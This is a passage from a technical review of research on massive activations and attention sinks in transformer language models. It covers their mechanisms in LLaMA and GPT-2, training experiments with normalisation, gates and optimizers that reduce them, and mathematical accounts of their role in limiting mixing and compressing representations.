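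They then fed the block random vectors from a heavy-tailed distribution. The output contained massive activations when they moved a vector's largest entry into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or channel 1742.

Their theorem describes what happens when one input channel $i$ takes a very large value $x$ and the others stay fixed. Gate entries with a positive weight for that channel grow in proportion to $x$, while SiLU pushes those with a negative weight towards zero. The up-projection also grows in proportion to $x$, so the output approaches

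$$x^2 \sum_{j:\,g_{ji}>0} g_{ji}\,u_{ji}\,\mathbf{w}_j,$$

where $g_{ji}$ and $u_{ji}$ are entries of the gate and up matrices and $\mathbf{w}_j$ is column $j$ of the down-projection. For channel 894, a single column accounts for 99.98% of the squared size of the terms, and that column has the same pattern of large entries as the spike. Mao and colleagues found two or three such columns in each of five other models.

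They also checked the assumption that SiLU changes almost nothing. The table gives the cosine similarity between the first token's gate vector before and after SiLU, and the ratio of its length after SiLU to its length before. Both should be close to 1 if the assumption holds.

| Model | Gating channel | Value that triggers the spike | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 310 | High | 0.97 | 0.81 |
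| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 717 | High | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 894 | High | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2 | Low | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 4626 | Low | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1395 | Low | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption approximately holds only for LLaMA2-7B, the model in which Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out the mechanism. It clearly fails in the two models at the bottom. But the test covers the whole expanded vector, which has 8,192 entries in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The amplifier needs SiLU to have little effect only on the few entries that feed the spike. If those entries have large positive gate values, the quadratic formula still holds for them. In both accounts, the output grows with the square of the input, through a few columns of the down-projection. The two accounts would coincide if $\mathbf{s}_\star$ pointed almost entirely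 along the gating channel.

An experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that the trigger involves more than one channel. They ran ten sentences through LLaMA-3.2-1B, overwrote channel 894 at the first token, and measured the average attention to that token in the next layer. With the channel at its normal value of about 8.8, the first token received 89% of the attention. This share hardly changed when they lowered the value as far as −2.5, although that range includes the values found at ordinary tokens. It fell to 46% only when they set the channel to −7.5 or below.

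An ordinary value in channel 894 is therefore not enough to remove the sink. Other channels probably also push the first token towards the trigger direction, and a strongly negative value in channel 894 can outweigh them. The purely quadratic formula predicts another spike at −25, since squaring removes the sign, but Mao and colleagues found none, presumably because SiLU had pushed the negative gate values to zero.

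Some of the remaining 46% would occur even without a sink. Early tokens have few other tokens to attend to, so evenly spread attention would still give the first token an average of 29% in a ten-token sentence.

### Which layer starts the spike

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* attributes massive activations to two components of a single layer in each model, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. The learned gain of the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block enlarges the first token's vector much more than the others, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it further. This is compatible with the quadratic formula, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues absorb the gain into the weight matrices.

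The removal tests in the same paper suggest that other layers also contribute. Without the RMSNorm, the spike shrank but remained. Without the feed-forward block, large values still arose in the middle layers, although they faded later. By contrast, Guo, Pai and colleagues found that removing the feed-forward block from either of the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B eliminated the spike, while removing a component from any other single layer did not.

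The papers also disagree about where the spike starts in Llama-3.1-8B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* lists layer 6, which is hard to reconcile with the removal experiment by Guo, Pai and colleagues. Mao and colleagues located the spike in the second layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek built on the same Llama model. For Qwen3-8B, both *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* and Sun, Canziani and colleagues give layer 7. Different criteria for the start of a spike might explain the Llama result, but the removal experiment is the stronger evidence.

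*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also reports that massive activations appear again at the first token in the last two layers, but does not explain why. Cancellation may be the reason, since a block that cancels a spike must write equally large values. In Qwen3-8B, the two cancelling blocks are the feed-forward blocks of the last two layers.

Some networks have no clear layer where the largest values start. In ResNet18, an image classifier without attention, Fahradyan and colleagues found that these values grow gradually from layer to layer.

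### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 has two components that LLaMA2-7B lacks. It adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position, and it adds a learned bias $\mathbf{b}_Q$ to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the version with 124 million weights to both. If $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the input at token $j$ and $\mathbf{W}_K$ the key matrix, then every attention score for token $j$ contains the term

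$$\Delta_j = \mathbf{b}_Q\cdot(\mathbf{W}_K^\top\mathbf{x}_j).$$

This term does not depend on which token is attending. If it is large for one token, all later tokens tend to attend to that token.

The first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with extreme values in channels 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The key matrices and query biases of later heads combine to give these same channels unusually large weights, so the signal greatly increases $\Delta_1$ for the first token.

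Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, taken from ordinary language, mathematics and code. They measured how much attention the first token received from tokens in the second half of the text, averaged over layers 4 to 11 of 12. If attention were spread evenly, the first token would receive about 0.034.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
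| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position vector replaced by the second | 0.017 |
| Processed signals of positions 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 |
| Raw position vectors of 1 and 2 swapped in the same place | 0.557 |
| First token's own embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| All feed-forward blocks skipped | 0.283 |
| Key weights for the three large channels set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random channels set to zero | 0.563 |

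The swaps provide the clearest evidence that later layers respond to the position signal as processed by the first feed-forward block. Exchanging the processed signals after that block eliminates the sink at position 1, but exchanging the raw position vectors there has almost no effect. Deleting the first word's embedding leaves the sink intact, so the word itself hardly matters. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit is incomplete, since some of the sink survives without the query biases or the three key channels.

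They conclude that no single circuit produces attention sinks in all transformers, because other models have sinks without query biases, without position vectors or without feed-forward blocks. This is convincing for specific parts, but at a coarser level GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B work similarly. In both, an early feed-forward block turns a signal that a token is first into very large values in a few channels, and the keys of many later heads depend on those channels. A theory of sinks might therefore apply to both models, even though a method for removing sinks from one might fail in the other.

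### Strong coupling to a constant

The tracing results allow a more precise account of how strongly the rest of the model depends on a spike token. Suppose that token $i$ gives a share $a_i$ of a head's attention to a spike token with value vector $\mathbf{v}_s$. The head's output is

$$\mathbf{o}_i = a_i\,\mathbf{v}_s + (1-a_i)\,\bar{\mathbf{v}}_i,$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{v}}_i$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. The spike token adds a multiple of a nearly fixed vector and scales down everything else. This is strong coupling, and it occurs in many heads and most layers. But it has few degrees of freedom, since $\mathbf{v}_s$ is almost constant and the effect on each head at each token depends on the single number $a_i$.

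The influence also runs almost entirely in one direction. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes attention as a network of links in which every later token can receive information from the first, but the first receives none from any other token. If every text begins with the same start-of-text marker, the marker's hidden state in each layer depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore describe such states as implicit parameters. The influence is not quite one-way for a full stop, which can receive information from earlier tokens.

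The spike token is nearly constant, so it does not add shared fluctuations that would prevent averaging. It is like the boiler in the earlier example of the insulated building, except that the rooms cannot change its temperature.

A mean-field theory that treats all channels as interchangeable would still fail for the spike token. An ordinary channel typically holds about $1/d$ of the vector's squared length, which shrinks as the model gets wider, but two spike channels can hold nearly all of the squared length at any width because RMSNorm fixes only the total. A theory that treated those channels separately would also have to predict the attention shares $a_i$, which vary widely even though the vector that the heads attend to is almost constant.

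## Training experiments: what produces the concentration and what it costs to avoid it

Deleting a component from a trained model shows how much that model relies on it, but not whether a model with a different design would have needed it. To find out, researchers train models from scratch, changing one choice at a time. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a standard 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model and 40 variants, and recorded how each choice affected perplexity, attention sinks and the largest activation.

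### Similar predictions, very different activations

The table shows the standard version and six of the variants, with perplexity on a sample of web text. The sink ratio here is the share of heads in which at least one token in the first half of a 64-token text receives, on average, more than 0.3 of the attention. Gu and colleagues used the same threshold but counted only the first token.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
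|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation, query-key version | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| A gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

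The size of the largest activation is a very poor guide to how well these models predict text. Four of the variants come within 0.1 of the standard model's perplexity, yet their largest activations differ by a factor of more than 400, from 92 to 38,470. The other two have perplexities of 9.8 and 10.4, compared with 10.1 for the standard model, a difference in loss of only about 0.03 per token.

The experiments have some weaknesses. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report no error bars, so a difference of 0.1 in perplexity may be chance, although a 400-fold difference in activation size almost certainly isn't. They say they trained on 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings of 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens give only 10 billion. The sinks were also still developing. With twice as much training, the sink ratio rose to 63.3%, while the largest activation fell to 1,848.

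### Normalisation

In the standard design, RMSNorm rescales the input of each block, but nothing limits the output. Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm after the block:

$$\mathbf{H}_{i+1} = \mathbf{H}_i + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{H}_i))\big).$$

Ignoring the learned gain, each block's output now has length $\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 channels, a block can add at most 64 to any one channel, so a value of 520 requires contributions from at least nine blocks.

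A large gain on one channel raises this limit. Gemma-2 also has this extra normalisation, yet Chen and colleagues found a value above 150,000 in its largest version. Sandwich normalisation made the spikes smaller in this experiment, but it does not guarantee small spikes in every model.

The query-key version keeps the normalisation of the output but, on the input side, normalises only the queries and keys. It almost eliminated the spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that spikes arise mainly because of their effect on the queries and keys. Another possible explanation is that, without RMSNorm on the whole input, a value in the thousands would enter the feed-forward blocks at full size and could do a lot of damage there, so training may keep values from growing that large.

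DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function like $\tanh(\alpha x)$, which acts on each channel separately, so one large channel no longer shrinks the others through a shared denominator. The largest activation fell to 153, but the sink ratio rose to 61.0%, and attention still concentrated on the first token. Sinks can therefore form without spikes, even though spikes help produce them in LLaMA2-7B.

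The type of feed-forward block made less difference. An older design without the product of gate and up-projection gave a largest activation of 3,369, close to the standard design's 3,818. With each feed-forward block replaced by a single linear layer or by more attention, activations still built up over several layers, to 688 and 637 respectively. Both changes made prediction worse, with perplexities of 12.5 and 10.8 respectively. The quadratic amplifier found in LLaMA2-7B makes spikes sudden and large, but spikes can form without it.

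Earlier work had already pointed to normalisation. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, compared several versions of normalisation in models with about 130 million weights. Outlier features emerged with all of them, including one with no learned gain, so the gain is not a necessary cause. The paper reports that Elhage and colleagues (2023) had reached the same conclusion about the choice of normalisation.

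He et al. then removed the usual normalisation layers. Their "Outlier Protected" block scales down its contributions to the residual stream and normalises queries and keys to stop attention scores from growing too large. To measure concentration, they calculate each channel's root-mean-square value over all tokens and take the kurtosis of these values. This ranges from 1, when all channels are equally large, to $d$, the number of channels, when only one channel is nonzero. Unlike the largest activation, it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the activations.

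In a standard model with 7 billion weights, the average kurtosis over layers passed 600 during training. With the new block it stayed below 10, and the loss was about the same. In a model with 4,096 channels, a kurtosis of 600 would correspond to about 7 effective channels, and a kurtosis of 10 to about 410. The 7-billion-weight runs were short, at 6 billion tokens, but a model with 1.2 billion weights gave a similar result over about 90 billion tokens. The training settings were tuned for the standard design, which makes the new block's similar loss more impressive.

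### Heads that need to do nothing

Normalisation may explain why the spikes are so large, but not why attention sinks survive without them. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) proposed an explanation, which Su and colleagues describe in their survey. When a head has nothing useful to add, it can add almost nothing by attending to a token whose value vector is very short. But softmax never gives the other tokens a weight of exactly zero, so pushing their weights closer to zero requires ever larger differences between scores, and training produces ever larger activations to create those differences.

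They tried two remedies. Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{s})+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\ \gamma \le 0.$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, for example, every weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero, so a head can ignore a token without an extreme score. The other remedy is a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. According to the survey, both greatly reduced the outliers. However, *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024) reports that outlier-free training with the original clipped softmax did not work for causal language models, which predict the next token. It proposes a modified version that does.

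Sun and colleagues tested a related idea in GPT-2. They gave every head a learned key $\mathbf{k}'$ and a learned value $\mathbf{v}'$, as if each text had one extra token that existed only inside that head. After training on about 2 billion tokens, this model had no massive activations and performed as well as the standard one. They report a perplexity of 3.04 for both, but this is probably the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21. Most of the attention had moved to the added vectors, even in the first layer.

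Adding a learned token at the start of the text did not remove the massive activations. That token has to pass through all the layers, so the network still has to turn it into a suitable sink. With $\mathbf{k}'$ and $\mathbf{v}'$, each head already has its own sink.

Sun and colleagues also tried three simpler changes, and none of them worked. One added a constant vector to each head's output, which cannot scale down the rest of the output. Another fixed both $\mathbf{k}'$ and $\mathbf{v}'$ at zero. This adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights of the real tokens can add up to less than one:

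$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

In *From Attention to Activation*, which Su and colleagues also review, the same formula reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. This is compatible with the results of Sun and colleagues, who measured activations rather than attention, because a head may stop using the first token as a sink while large activations remain elsewhere in the computation. Su and colleagues also mention a drop in kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1, but they credit it once to this formula and once to a new optimizer from the same paper, so the separate effect of each is unclear.

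Gu and colleagues traced attention sinks to the normalisation inside softmax. They tried sigmoid attention, which calculates each weight separately. They also gave the heads learned key biases, and the sink moved from the first token to the bias, according to the survey. A sigmoid head no longer has to put surplus attention somewhere, but it could still give the first token a high weight every time, so Su and colleagues go too far in saying that sigmoid attention makes sinks impossible by construction.

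### Gates

When a head gives a share $a_i$ of its attention to a spike token with a very short value vector, the main effect is to scale the other tokens' contribution to its output by $1-a_i$, a number between 0 and 1. A gate supplies such a number directly, so it can replace a sink.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested gates at a much larger scale, training on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Their models included an ordinary one with 1.7 billion weights and mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion. A gate on the attention output worked best. According to the survey, the share of attention on the first token, averaged over layers, fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Training loss was also lower, with fewer sudden jumps. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to two effects of the gate, which makes the attention block less linear and sets much of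 the output close to zero. The first effect has little to do with sinks, so the lower loss does not show that sinks had been doing harm.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues then tested what information the gate needs. All the models in this table have a perplexity between 10.0 and 10.2.

| What the gate depends on | Number of gates | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current hidden state | One per channel | 4.5% | 202 |
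| Current hidden state | One per head | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current hidden state | One per token | 31.2% | 316 |
| Original token embedding | – | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| Position in the text | – | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | One per head | 41.3% | 1,884 |

Gates removed most of the sinks only when they responded to the current hidden state and had a separate value for each head or channel. This is good evidence that sinks act as gates, because the replacement works only when it, like a sink, can turn individual heads up or down depending on the text. It also fits An and colleagues' experiments, in which a learned, context-dependent scaling factor removed the outliers and sped up training.

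### Head size and short texts

A head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from the keys of other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by dividing a fixed total of 4,096 attention dimensions into heads of different sizes. With 512 heads of 8 dimensions, the sink ratio was 11.0%. It rose with every increase in head size, to 46.0% for the standard 32 heads of 128 dimensions and 52.1% for 16 heads of 256. But the smallest heads also gave worse perplexity, 10.7 compared with 10.1 for the two largest sizes.

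Text length also seems to matter. Xiao and colleagues later suggested that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby words, since a head that puts its surplus attention on the first token can ignore distant words. To test this, Sun, Canziani and colleagues counted the training loss only at later positions, where every prediction has a long text before it. When they left out the first 1,024 positions, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%. In one run that left out the first 2,048, it was 1.2%.

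One paper concludes that sinks are largely a product of training on short contexts. But it reports measuring all sink ratios on texts of 64 tokens, including those for models that never had to predict anything at such early positions during training. The heads in these models might behave differently further into a text, where the models were trained to predict tokens.

The spikes instead grew, reaching 38,470 in the first of these runs. This counts against the idea that spikes exist mainly to produce sinks, because this model has very large spikes but few sinks, at least on short texts. The query-key version of sandwich normalisation has sinks without large spikes, so there is evidence that either can occur without much of the other.

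### The optimizer

Optimizers are the rules that update the weights during training. The usual choice is Adam, which changes each weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v$ a running average of the squared gradient, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a small constant. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives each weight its own effective step size.

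Adam scales each parameter's update separately, so it treats the channels as special. Rotating the coordinate system changes the path Adam follows, while plain gradient descent follows the same path expressed in the new coordinates. Adam's dependence on the coordinate system could explain why large values gather in single channels instead of spreading over many. Elhage and colleagues found support for this explanation using random rotations, and He and colleagues found more using SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system that it adapts during training.

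He and colleagues compared these choices in models with 125 million weights, including one with Bondarenko and colleagues' gate. Each cell below gives the average kurtosis, then the perplexity.

| Training settings | Standard | Gated attention | Outlier Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings, Adam | 25.6 / 16.00 | 4.5 / 15.63 | 3.6 / 15.64 |
| No dropout, higher learning rate, Adam | 61.4 / 15.40 | 28.8 / 14.99 | 12.0 / 14.96 |
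| The same, with a larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 / 15.19 | 16.0 / 14.78 | 6.0 / 14.89 |
| No dropout, higher learning rate, SOAP | 5.1 / 14.80 | 16.7 / 14.65 | 1.2 / 14.71 |

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a low learning rate had been limiting the outliers. When dropout was removed and the learning rate was raised, the models predicted better, but the kurtosis in the gated model rose from 4.5 to 28.8. A gate on the attention output is therefore not always enough to prevent outlier features. With SOAP, the standard model predicted better and had lower kurtosis, so better prediction does not require more concentration.

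SOAP with the Outlier Protected block lowered the kurtosis the most, to 1.2, close to the minimum of 1. The gated model with SOAP predicted very slightly better but had a kurtosis of 16.7. He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from the interaction between the usual normalisation and optimizers like Adam. This fits their results better than either cause alone, because changing just one of the two was enough to greatly reduce the kurtosis.

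The choice of remedy matters more at larger scales. Raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ also kept the peak kurtosis of a standard model with 7 billion weights below 10, but it slowed training considerably.

Park and colleagues (2025) combined several of these ideas in what they call outlier-safe pre-training. They used Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole. They also gave RMSNorm one learned gain for the whole layer instead of one per channel, and added a learned matrix after the token embeddings to spread large values over more channels. Muon alone did not remove enough of the outliers. With all three changes, they report that a model with 1.4 billion weights had no extreme activations after training on a trillion tokens. Apart from the gated models, this is the longest outlier-free run described here, and it weakens the suspicion that such models would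 develop outliers with more training.

A more direct method, TWEO, adds a penalty for extreme activations to the training loss. According to the survey, this reduced the largest activations from over 10,000 to below 20, and the model performed about as well as a standard one.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, also limits the spikes. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their model without it, the largest activation more than tripled. They suggest that this has little effect on the rest of the model, because RMSNorm's output barely changes when a spike grows.

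They also propose the sink ratio as a sign of how well training is going, since it was highest near the best learning rates. This works only within narrow limits. Keeping the learning rate high until the end raised the sink ratio to 56.8% but worsened perplexity to 10.7. Adding a gate removed most of the sinks without affecting perplexity.

### Released models with gates or sink terms

Some developers have now built these changes into models that they release. Su and colleagues list four examples. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use gated attention, while OpenAI's gpt-oss and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash add a learned number for each head to the denominator of the softmax:

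$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{b + \sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The term $b$ acts like a sink token with a constant score and a value vector of zero. It lets a head leave part of its attention unused without needing a real token to absorb it.

The two approaches seem to affect massive activations differently. By Chen and colleagues' definition, three versions of Qwen3.5 have no massive activations, but gpt-oss does. The gpt-oss result matches the GPT-2 experiment in which adding 1 to the denominator left the massive activations in place. This comparison is only weak evidence about gates, because Qwen3.5 also uses linear attention in most of its layers and differs from gpt-oss in many other ways.

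These releases show that developers are willing to use such designs in large models, but not how the same models would have turned out with standard attention. The controlled experiments are still the better guide to that.

### What it costs

Avoiding large activations did little or no harm to model quality by the measures in these experiments. Sandwich normalisation, DynamicTanh and gates left perplexity the same or slightly better, as did the Outlier Protected block at several model sizes. The drawbacks are mostly practical. According to the survey, most of these methods require training a model from scratch, some gates add a considerable number of weights, and a modified softmax may not work with the fast attention software that developers already use.

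Measuring only perplexity could also miss a loss of ability. Removing the super experts from DeepSeek-R1 raised its average loss only moderately but destroyed its ability to solve mathematical problems. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not report scores on such tasks for their variants, so their claim that one can suppress spikes or sinks without harm applies only to average prediction. Su and colleagues warn that flattening the attention could hurt tasks in which a head must pick out a particular token.

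### Whether the concentration has only moved

The experiments suggest that extreme values result from design choices and that language modelling does not require them. However, the function behind them may remain in another form. Attention sinks often persist when the extreme values disappear, and when the sinks disappear too, it is usually because the designers have added a gate or an artificial sink that serves the same function.

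*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers help the network rescale its other values. Its PreAffine method, tested on mixture-of-experts models with 24 billion weights, gives the model learned scaling factors that could do this instead. Large activations appeared during the first 10% of training and then faded, while some of the scaling factors grew large. The paper suggests that these parameters had absorbed the outliers, moving the concentration from the activations to the weights.

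Their other method, GatedNorm, adds a gate to the normalisation, and activations stayed small from the start. Channels with large values tended to get smaller gate values, which made the sizes of the channels more even. The model still rescales its values without relying on a few extreme channels.

The objection therefore holds for the function but not always for the concentration. Which replacement a model uses matters a great deal for simple aggregate laws. With an ordinary sink, thousands of tokens depend on the same spike token. With a learned $\mathbf{k}'$ or $b$, they depend on a fixed parameter, which can enter a theory as a constant. With a gate, each token's output depends on a factor computed from that token's own hidden state, so no single token has to influence all the others.

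A vector can also stay concentrated when its largest activations shrink. If one of 4,096 channels held 92, the largest value in the query-key version of sandwich normalisation, and the others all had magnitude 0.5, that one channel would still make up 89% of the squared length. If the others had magnitude 2, its share would be about 34%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report the largest value but not the typical one, so their experiments alone cannot show how many channels contribute substantially. The kurtosis measured by He and colleagues does show that, in the models they trained, the large values had spread out over a substantial share of the channels.

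## Mathematical accounts of what sinks and massive activations do

Gates can replace attention sinks without harming prediction, so sinks presumably do something that gates can also do. To work out what that is, some theorists derive limits on how far information can spread between tokens, or on how varied the hidden states can be. Others prove that softmax attention cannot solve certain tasks without a sink.

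### A brake on mixing

An attention head averages value vectors, and repeated averaging makes token vectors more alike. In a transformer with no residual connections and no nonlinear functions, the hidden states approach their common mean exponentially fast with depth. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that a milder form of this over-mixing can occur in real models, and that sinks slow it down.

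They measure mixing by how much the final vector of token $j$ changes after a small change to the starting vector of token $i$. The change travels along paths that pass through one token in each layer. With $L$ layers, $H$ heads and $C$ as the largest factor by which any layer can stretch a change, their bound is

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathbf{v}_j^{(L)}}{\partial \mathbf{v}_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{\alpha}^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}_{k_1,i}.$$

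Here $\bar{\alpha}_{jk}$ is the attention that token $j$ gives to token $k$, summed over heads, plus $1/H$ if $j = k$ to account for the residual connection.

The first token attends only to itself, so no path from a later token can pass through it. When later tokens attend to it, they therefore have less attention left for each other. In a model with one head per layer, if every later token gives 90% of its attention to the first, a path of three steps, each between two different later tokens, has a weight of at most 0.1³ = 0.001.

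The derivation ignores normalisation and treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also change the weights. The result is also only an upper bound, so it shows that sinks can restrict mixing, but not that a model without them would mix too much.

To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed single words in prompts for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The change spread much more when they left out the start-of-text marker, which normally serves as the sink. But leaving out the marker can also break a model. In a small model they had trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (perplexity from about 15 to 1,900).

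The account also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the model with 8 billion weights give the marker, on average, more than 80% of their attention, compared with 73% of heads at 70 billion weights and 78% at 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues also trained models with about 120 million weights on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Sinks hardly formed with texts of 128 tokens and were much more common with longer texts.

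The second result is hard to reconcile with an experiment by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who found far fewer sinks when they left early positions out of the training loss. The two experiments are not equivalent, because long training texts also contain many predictions with little text before them. But if sinks exist to prevent over-mixing in long texts, training only on late predictions should not make them rarer. The drop is therefore evidence against the over-mixing account, unless it results from measuring sinks only on short texts.

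It is also unclear how much a model gains from having more sinks. In another set of small models, Barbero and colleagues varied the use of markers and whether tokens could attend to earlier documents. Except when they removed a marker that the model had always seen in the first position, the sink ratio ranged from 28% to 91%, while the loss stayed between 2.67 and 2.70.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and ordinary tokens. The second kind of mixing would matter because a head that gives 90% of its attention to a token with an ordinary value vector would mostly copy that token's content everywhere, so a sink limits mixing only if its value vector adds little.

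In the paper's main intervention, removing the sink token's value vector restored attention sinks even with massive activations completely suppressed. This suggests that a sink needs a harmless value vector, and that a massive activation is only one way to provide it. The paper also claims to explain why gates and some normalisation layers remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. The DynamicTanh model described earlier fits this pattern, but the model with a gate on each head does not, because it had few sinks.

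### One long row in a matrix

Massive activations also affect statistics calculated over a whole text. Suppose that the hidden states of all tokens at one layer form the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{X}$, with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. The square $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest part of the matrix's total squared length that lies along any single direction. With $p_j = \sigma_j^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^2$, the entropy

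$$H(\mathbf{X}) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

is zero if all rows lie along one direction, which means that the matrix has rank one. It is $\log_2 r$ if $r$ directions share the squared length equally. Earlier work had found that this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers of language models, a pattern known as a compression valley.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one extremely long row forces such a drop. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's row $\mathbf{x}_0$, $R$ the summed squared lengths of the others, and $\theta_i$ the angle between $\mathbf{x}_0$ and row $i$. Then

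$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0} \lVert\mathbf{x}_i\rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i.$$

The proof is short. The direction of $\mathbf{x}_0$ contains all of $M$ and a share $\cos^2\theta_i$ of every other row's squared length, and the best direction must contain at least as much. Dividing by the total gives a lower limit $p = (M + \alpha R)/(M + R)$ for the largest share, and an upper limit for the entropy of a matrix of rank $r$:

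$$H(\mathbf{X}) \le -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) + (1-p)\log_2(r-1).$$

The right-hand side is the entropy when the other $r-1$ directions share the remaining $1-p$ equally. As $M/R$ grows, $p$ approaches 1 and the bound approaches zero.

A matrix with three tokens and three channels shows how this works:

$$\mathbf{X} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $M = 100$, $R = 4$ and $\alpha R = 1$, so $p = 101/104 \approx 0.97$. The entropy can be at most 0.22 bits, and it is actually 0.20 bits. If the 10 were replaced by 1, the entropy would be 1.11 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58.

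The theorem assumes nothing about how a transformer works, so it applies to any matrix, but this also limits what it can explain. In the example, the second and third rows stay the same whether the first row contains 10 or 1, and their entropy without the first row is 0.81 bits in both cases. Low entropy for the whole matrix therefore does not show that the ordinary tokens have become more alike or lost information.

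The bound also weakens as the text gets longer, because $R$ grows with every token while $M$ stays the same. Suppose the earlier example vector is the only spike token, and every other token is perpendicular to it and has 4,096 entries of magnitude 0.5. The spike token's share of the total squared length is then 99% in a text of 100 tokens, 89% at 1,024, 68% at 4,096 and 21% at 32,000. The length of the text does not affect how strongly a few channels dominate within the spike token.

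Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models, with 410 million to about 8 billion weights, on some 7,500 school mathematics problems. In the layers where the first token's vector became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer, the entropy fell and the sink ratio rose. From one layer to the next, changes in the vector's length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, but only 0.58 with changes in the sink ratio. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the theoretical limit nearly matched the measured entropy. The same pattern appeared in three models with 70 to 120 billion weights, but they were tested on only one prompt.

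Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the start-of-text marker in Llama-3-8B. The spike did not form, the normalized entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink ratio fell from at least 0.85 to zero. The entropy result follows almost arithmetically from removing the long row. The disappearance of the sinks is more informative, because the theorem does not cover attention. However, they acknowledge that some models keep their sinks after the entropy has recovered.

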